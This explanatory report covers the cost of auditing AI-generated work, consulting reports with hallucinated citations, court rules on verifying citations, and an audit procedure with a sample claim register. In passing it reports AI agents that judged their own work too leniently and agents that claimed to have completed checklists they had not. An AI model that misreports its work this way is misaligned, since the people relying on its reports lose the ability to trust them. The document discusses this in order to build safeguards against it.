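Among the AI checkers with measured costs, checking a claim with GPT-4.1 cost between $0.18 and $1.16 at December 2025 prices. The most expensive checker was also the most accurate, at 83.4%. Checking ten related claims together reduced its cost to $0.21 per claim and its accuracy to 76.3%. A deeper search raised another checker's cost from $0.18 to $0.28, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

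Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that checking AI-generated false news articles with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them. These articles were meant to mislead, so the ratio may differ for ordinary reports.

In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a software-writing agent's work raised the total cost of the job to between 2.1 and 3.9 times the cost without a checker. Checking only selected steps kept the total close to the original cost if the checks were rare or if they shortened the agent's work enough to offset their own cost.

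## Auditing practice in organisations

Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, three of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, have published reports with false claims or references to sources that don't exist. Each time, people outside the firm found the errors after publication. The firms needed different checks to catch them earlier.

### Three consulting reports

Deloitte published its report for the Australian government in July 2025. In late August the Australian Financial Review reported multiple errors that the researcher Chris Rudge had found in it. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte replaced the report with a version dated 26 September. The firm removed invented quotes attributed to a federal court judge, along with references to nonexistent reports by experts in law and software engineering.

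Looking up each reference and comparing each quote with the judge's words would have exposed these errors before delivery. Deloitte wrote that its changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". That may be true if other evidence supports the findings, but a reader can't confirm it without a record of which sources each finding depends on.

KPMG needed a different check, on its claims about named organisations. In October 2025 it published a report on customer experience and AI agents that included case studies of such organisations. When the Financial Times asked, the bank UBS, Transport for London, the Swiss railways and Britain's National Health Service all disputed what the report said about their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

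GPTZero found the errors and published its analysis in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which also advertises the citation checker GPTZero sells. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the Financial Times verified the passages GPTZero had flagged, so GPTZero isn't the only source for the evidence on the four disputed case studies, though it is for the counts that follow.

GPTZero judged 5 of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 seemed to point to real sources but had wrong titles, authors or dates, and GPTZero called 16 of these hallucinations. The remaining 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero then compared the 33 identifiable sources with KPMG's claims. Combining its two published lists gives these totals:

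| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of KPMG's five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 flawed ones. These are small numbers and one company's judgements, but they suggest that looking up the references would not have been enough. Somebody had to read the sources, or ask the organisations whether the descriptions were right. KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, though the release doesn't mention AI. In its source on the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human employees.

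A later part of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. In one, PwC claims that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited pages mentions it. GPTZero found some evidence of PwC surveys with that name in Australia between 2018 and 2023, but they don't match the framework in the report. PwC could have checked the claim against its own contracts, which should show which governments are its clients.

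In another of the four reports, PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the cited source gives 3.58 million. GPTZero suspects that PwC, or an AI tool, confused the number of charging points with the number of electric cars sold. If so, the 13 million is a misattributed number, and reading its label in the source would have revealed the mistake.

PwC told the Financial Times that it has quality control processes for research and expects all its staff to follow them, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. International Accounting Bulletin reports that PwC Middle East also said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". Replacing a citation fixes a wrong link, but if no source supports the claim, PwC has to remove the claim as well.

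### Proven and suspected use of AI

Deloitte is the only one of the three firms known to have confirmed using AI for its report. In the revised version, it discloses that it used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system. AI is therefore the likely source of the invented quotes, though the disclosure alone doesn't prove it.

The evidence against KPMG is indirect. GPTZero argues that a person would not consistently paraphrase titles or mistake a topic for an author. This is plausible, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

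One web address in the PwC reports contains the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", so somebody probably copied the link from ChatGPT, but the tag doesn't show whether AI wrote the text around it. GPTZero's detector gave the Citizen Pulse report an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated. Fortune (2026) notes that critics often fault such detectors for false alarms, so this score is weak evidence. The reports also contain ordinary human slips, such as a missing letter and misnumbered footnotes. PwC has not explained how the errors got in, and The Decoder leaves open whether AI caused them.

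An auditor can find the errors without knowing whether a person or a model made them. Comparing the 13 million figure with its source is enough to expose that mistake.

### What courts require

The French data consultant Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court cases involving invented or suspect AI-generated material. According to Hobbs and Hinson, it contained 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries on 12 November 2026. Because the database includes suspect material, the total is not a count of proven AI inventions. The database also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often lawyers file them.

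Penalties for citing nonexistent cases vary. *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit fined a lawyer $1,000 for a brief, admittedly drafted with AI, that cited several nonexistent cases. The court also referred the matter to Maryland's disciplinary authorities. Hobbs and Hinson cite a California appeals court that imposed a $5,000 penalty over a single nonexistent case. They also describe a federal court in Wyoming that sanctioned three lawyers after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious.

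The Tenth Circuit proposed a verification rule in September 2026 and adopted it on 20 November, becoming the first federal appeals court to do so. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. The fullest account is РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency that used the court's published materials. Lawyers may still use AI, but they must confirm that a person has checked three things:

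- Every cited authority exists.
- The quotations and citations are accurate.
- The cited decisions support the arguments in the filing.

The same duty applies to people who represent themselves. The third check goes further than an earlier order from the same court. In December 2025 the Tenth Circuit (2025) required one litigant to state under penalty of perjury whether she had used generative AI, and to verify that her citations referred to real cases. She could have met the citation requirement with a real case that decided something other than what she claimed.

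If a filing breaks the new rule, the court can disregard an argument, strike the document from the record or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose fines, start disciplinary proceedings and make the offender pay the other side's legal costs. The court can impose these penalties on the lawyer who signed, the client or both.

Lawyers disagree about whether courts need such rules. The Fifth Circuit in New Orleans dropped a similar proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. Their objection was reasonable, since lawyers are already responsible for the documents they sign. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, for example, treats a signature as a certification and does not accept the use of AI as a defence.

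Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, agreed that lawyers already have to check their filings, but said the court keeps receiving AI-generated material that nobody has checked properly (Reuters, relayed in InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи*, 2026). The new rule at least spells out which checks a signature covers. It is not known whether this reduces errors. According to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026), Charlotin found fewer cases in 2026 than before and credits greater awareness and better models. That decline came before the rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused it.

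Other courts define the duty to verify differently. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification by "a person responsible for the document". Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges extended the duty from citations to AI-generated evidence and threatened sanctions that could end a case. In Pennsylvania, a committee that advises the state's supreme court was still considering a verification duty in November 2026, according to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

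Publishers and audit regulators also hold people responsible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI systems as authors because they can't answer for the work, so the human authors are responsible for any AI-generated material they submit. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, requires the records of a company audit to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Both sets of rules make clear who is responsible, but that person's organisation decides most of how the work is checked.

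### An audit procedure

The following procedure combines checks from the research on AI-generated work with lessons from the consulting and court cases. Experiments support some steps, while others rest on individual cases or judgement.

1. **Freeze the list of claims.** Someone other than the writing agent lists every claim in the document and stores a dated copy. The list should include work that the plan promised, because an agent's own list may leave out what it never did. One benchmark agent overlooked four planned runs in this way. The support for this step consists of such cases.

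2. **Link each claim to evidence.** A number needs a log entry or a calculation that reproduces it, and a citation needs the relevant passage. A claim about a client needs a contract or the client's confirmation. This step has good experimental support. An AI auditor was far better at finding falsified claims when it had the research record than when it had only the report.

3. **Keep logs that the writing agent cannot alter.** A match between report and log proves little if the agent can edit both. This is a logical argument, and no experiment cited here measures how many errors protected logs prevent. Companies now also have a legal reason to keep such records. In a memo of 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the instructions people gave an AI system, the decisions they made and what the system did.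 Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, notes that the memo creates no new obligations. But companies may have to justify zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider stores neither prompts nor outputs.

4. **Assign a checker who did not write the work.** Agents were too lenient towards their own work in 58 of the 64 benchmark runs that researchers examined closely. A second reader with the same text may miss the same errors, so the checker also needs the work files and sources. For human authors, insisting on a separate checker is a matter of judgement here. The Tenth Circuit's rule, as reported, requires a human check but not a second person.

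5. **Read the code, then rerun the key results.** In one test, rerunning alone would have passed 8 repositories whose code did not match the text. The checker should choose the results by their importance, since a rerun can take much longer than a log entry.

6. **Record unverifiable claims as such.** GPTZero did this with the 12 KPMG citations it couldn't identify, instead of counting them as false. What happens next is a judgement. A minor claim can stay in the document with a note, but the conclusion should not depend on an unverifiable one.

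7. **Sign off by name.** The person who signs lists which claims somebody checked, which ones nobody checked and which remain unverifiable. This step rests on legal and professional practice. A signature gives a court or client someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't find errors.

8. **Carry corrections into every document that reused the claim.** KPMG published its report in several national versions that were largely identical, so one correction would have had to reach all of them. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had also repeated its claims, and GPTZero showed chatbots citing the report. GPTZero's chief executive Edward Tian calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. A firm can correct its own documents and notify publications it knows about, but it can't reach every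 copy. The case for this step comes from examples like KPMG.

### A completed claim register entry

A claim register is a table with one entry for each claim, and it holds the results of all eight steps. The entry below is invented. It covers the first claim in the customer-message report, in the version with the faulty scoring script:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | "The trained model put 91.4% of the 2,000 test messages into the right category" |
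| Location | Summary, first sentence; list frozen on 3 March |
| Importance | High, because the recommendation depends on it |
| Evidence | Log of run 17 (accuracy 0.914), scoring script, saved predictions |
| Log protection | The platform wrote the log; the agent could read it but not change it |
| Traceable | Yes |
| Check | Read the scoring script, then recounted the saved predictions |
| Finding | The script counted 200 messages without a category as correct; the right count is 1,628 of 2,000, or 81.4% |
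| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Checker | R. Meyer, who did not work on the project; 4 March, 20 minutes |
| Claims that depend on it | The 3.2-point lead; the explanation of why the model does better; the prediction of more than 93% |
| Reused in | Management slides, page 4; budget request, page 2 |
| Correction | Summary and slides corrected on 5 March; budget request withdrawn |
| Sign-off | L. Haddad, head of customer service, 6 March |

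The entry records "traceable" and "verdict" separately because the number was in the right log but was still wrong. Meyer could not have recorded this in a register with a single "verified" box.

The list of dependent claims keeps Meyer from correcting only part of the summary. If Meyer changed only the percentage, the summary would still describe the new model as better, although at 81.4% it is 6.8 points worse than the keyword list. The agent's explanation of the supposed lead must also be removed, and the prediction of more than 93% needs a new basis.

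Software can fill in part of such a register. For each claim, Hobbs and Hinson's checking system reports a verdict, a short reason, the sources it consulted and the passages it relied on. It lists opinions and forecasts without scoring them. A person still has to fill in the fields on reuse and sign-off, because these depend on how the organisation used the document.

### Signing without checking

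PwC's quality control processes did not prevent the errors in its four reports. PwC's public statements don't make clear whether the people involved didn't follow the processes or the processes didn't include comparing claims with sources. Even when an organisation has a sign-off rule, people can sign without checking anything, much as some agents wrote that they had worked through a checklist when they hadn't.

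One remedy for empty sign-offs is to ask checkers to record something they would normally learn only by doing the check. Meyer's entry contains the number of miscounted messages and the corrected total, which are harder to fill in without opening the files than a box marked "checked". A checker could still avoid the work by asking an AI model to complete the entry.

An organisation can also plant known errors in a copy of the report and see how many the checker finds. The PhD students who checked AI-generated research reports had to pass a hidden test of this kind to receive full pay. A few planted errors give only a rough measure. If a checker finds 6 out of 10, the true recall could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. The organisation should therefore combine results from several reports. It should also make sure never to publish the altered copies.

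Hobbs and Hinson point out that flagging a true statement wastes an expert's time and teaches people to ignore the checker. Their system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, so in a sample it wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but it also caught fewer unsupported ones. Which error matters more depends on the document. In a medical report, for example, missing a wrong dose is usually worse than rereading several correct ones.

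### Does checking cancel the time saved?

A common objection is that full verification takes away the time AI saves. Suppose a person would need H hours to produce a report, and needs A hours to instruct an agent and read its draft. If the report has n claims and each takes c minutes to check, the net saving in hours is

H − A − nc/60

The best measured value for c is 25 minutes per claim, from the study with PhD students. A report might take an analyst 24 hours to write, or one hour of handling the agent plus the time to check the claims. Checking 40 claims takes 16.7 hours, so the company still saves 6.3 hours. With 60 claims, it loses 2 hours. The break-even point is about 55 claims.

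The estimate of 25 minutes per claim is probably too high for routine business claims, because the study covered specialised research. Many checks are also faster when the agent has linked its claims to evidence. If 30 of the 40 claims take 5 minutes each and the other 10 take 25, checking them all takes 6.7 hours and the saving rises to 16.3 hours. The 5 minutes is an assumption, so a company should time its own checks before relying on this estimate.

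AI checkers are much cheaper. At the prices given earlier, they could check 40 claims for $7 to $46, but they make enough mistakes that a person would still have to check the claims they flag and the claims that matter most.

The calculation also includes no time for checking the analyst's own report. If the company would have spent 8 hours reviewing that report, using AI adds only 8.7 hours of checking, and the saving on the 40-claim report is 14.3 hours instead of 6.3.

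The objection is strongest for short documents with many citations. Suppose a person could write a two-page summary with 20 cited claims in 4 hours. Checking an AI-generated version at 25 minutes per claim takes more than 8 hours, so the agent saves no time. A careful human writer reads the sources before citing them, but someone who uses an agent has to read them afterwards. If nobody reads them, part of the apparent time saving comes from skipping that work.

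A company can also reduce the time spent checking by asking for fewer claims. If each claim takes 25 minutes to check, leaving out 15 that no reader needs saves more than 6 hours.
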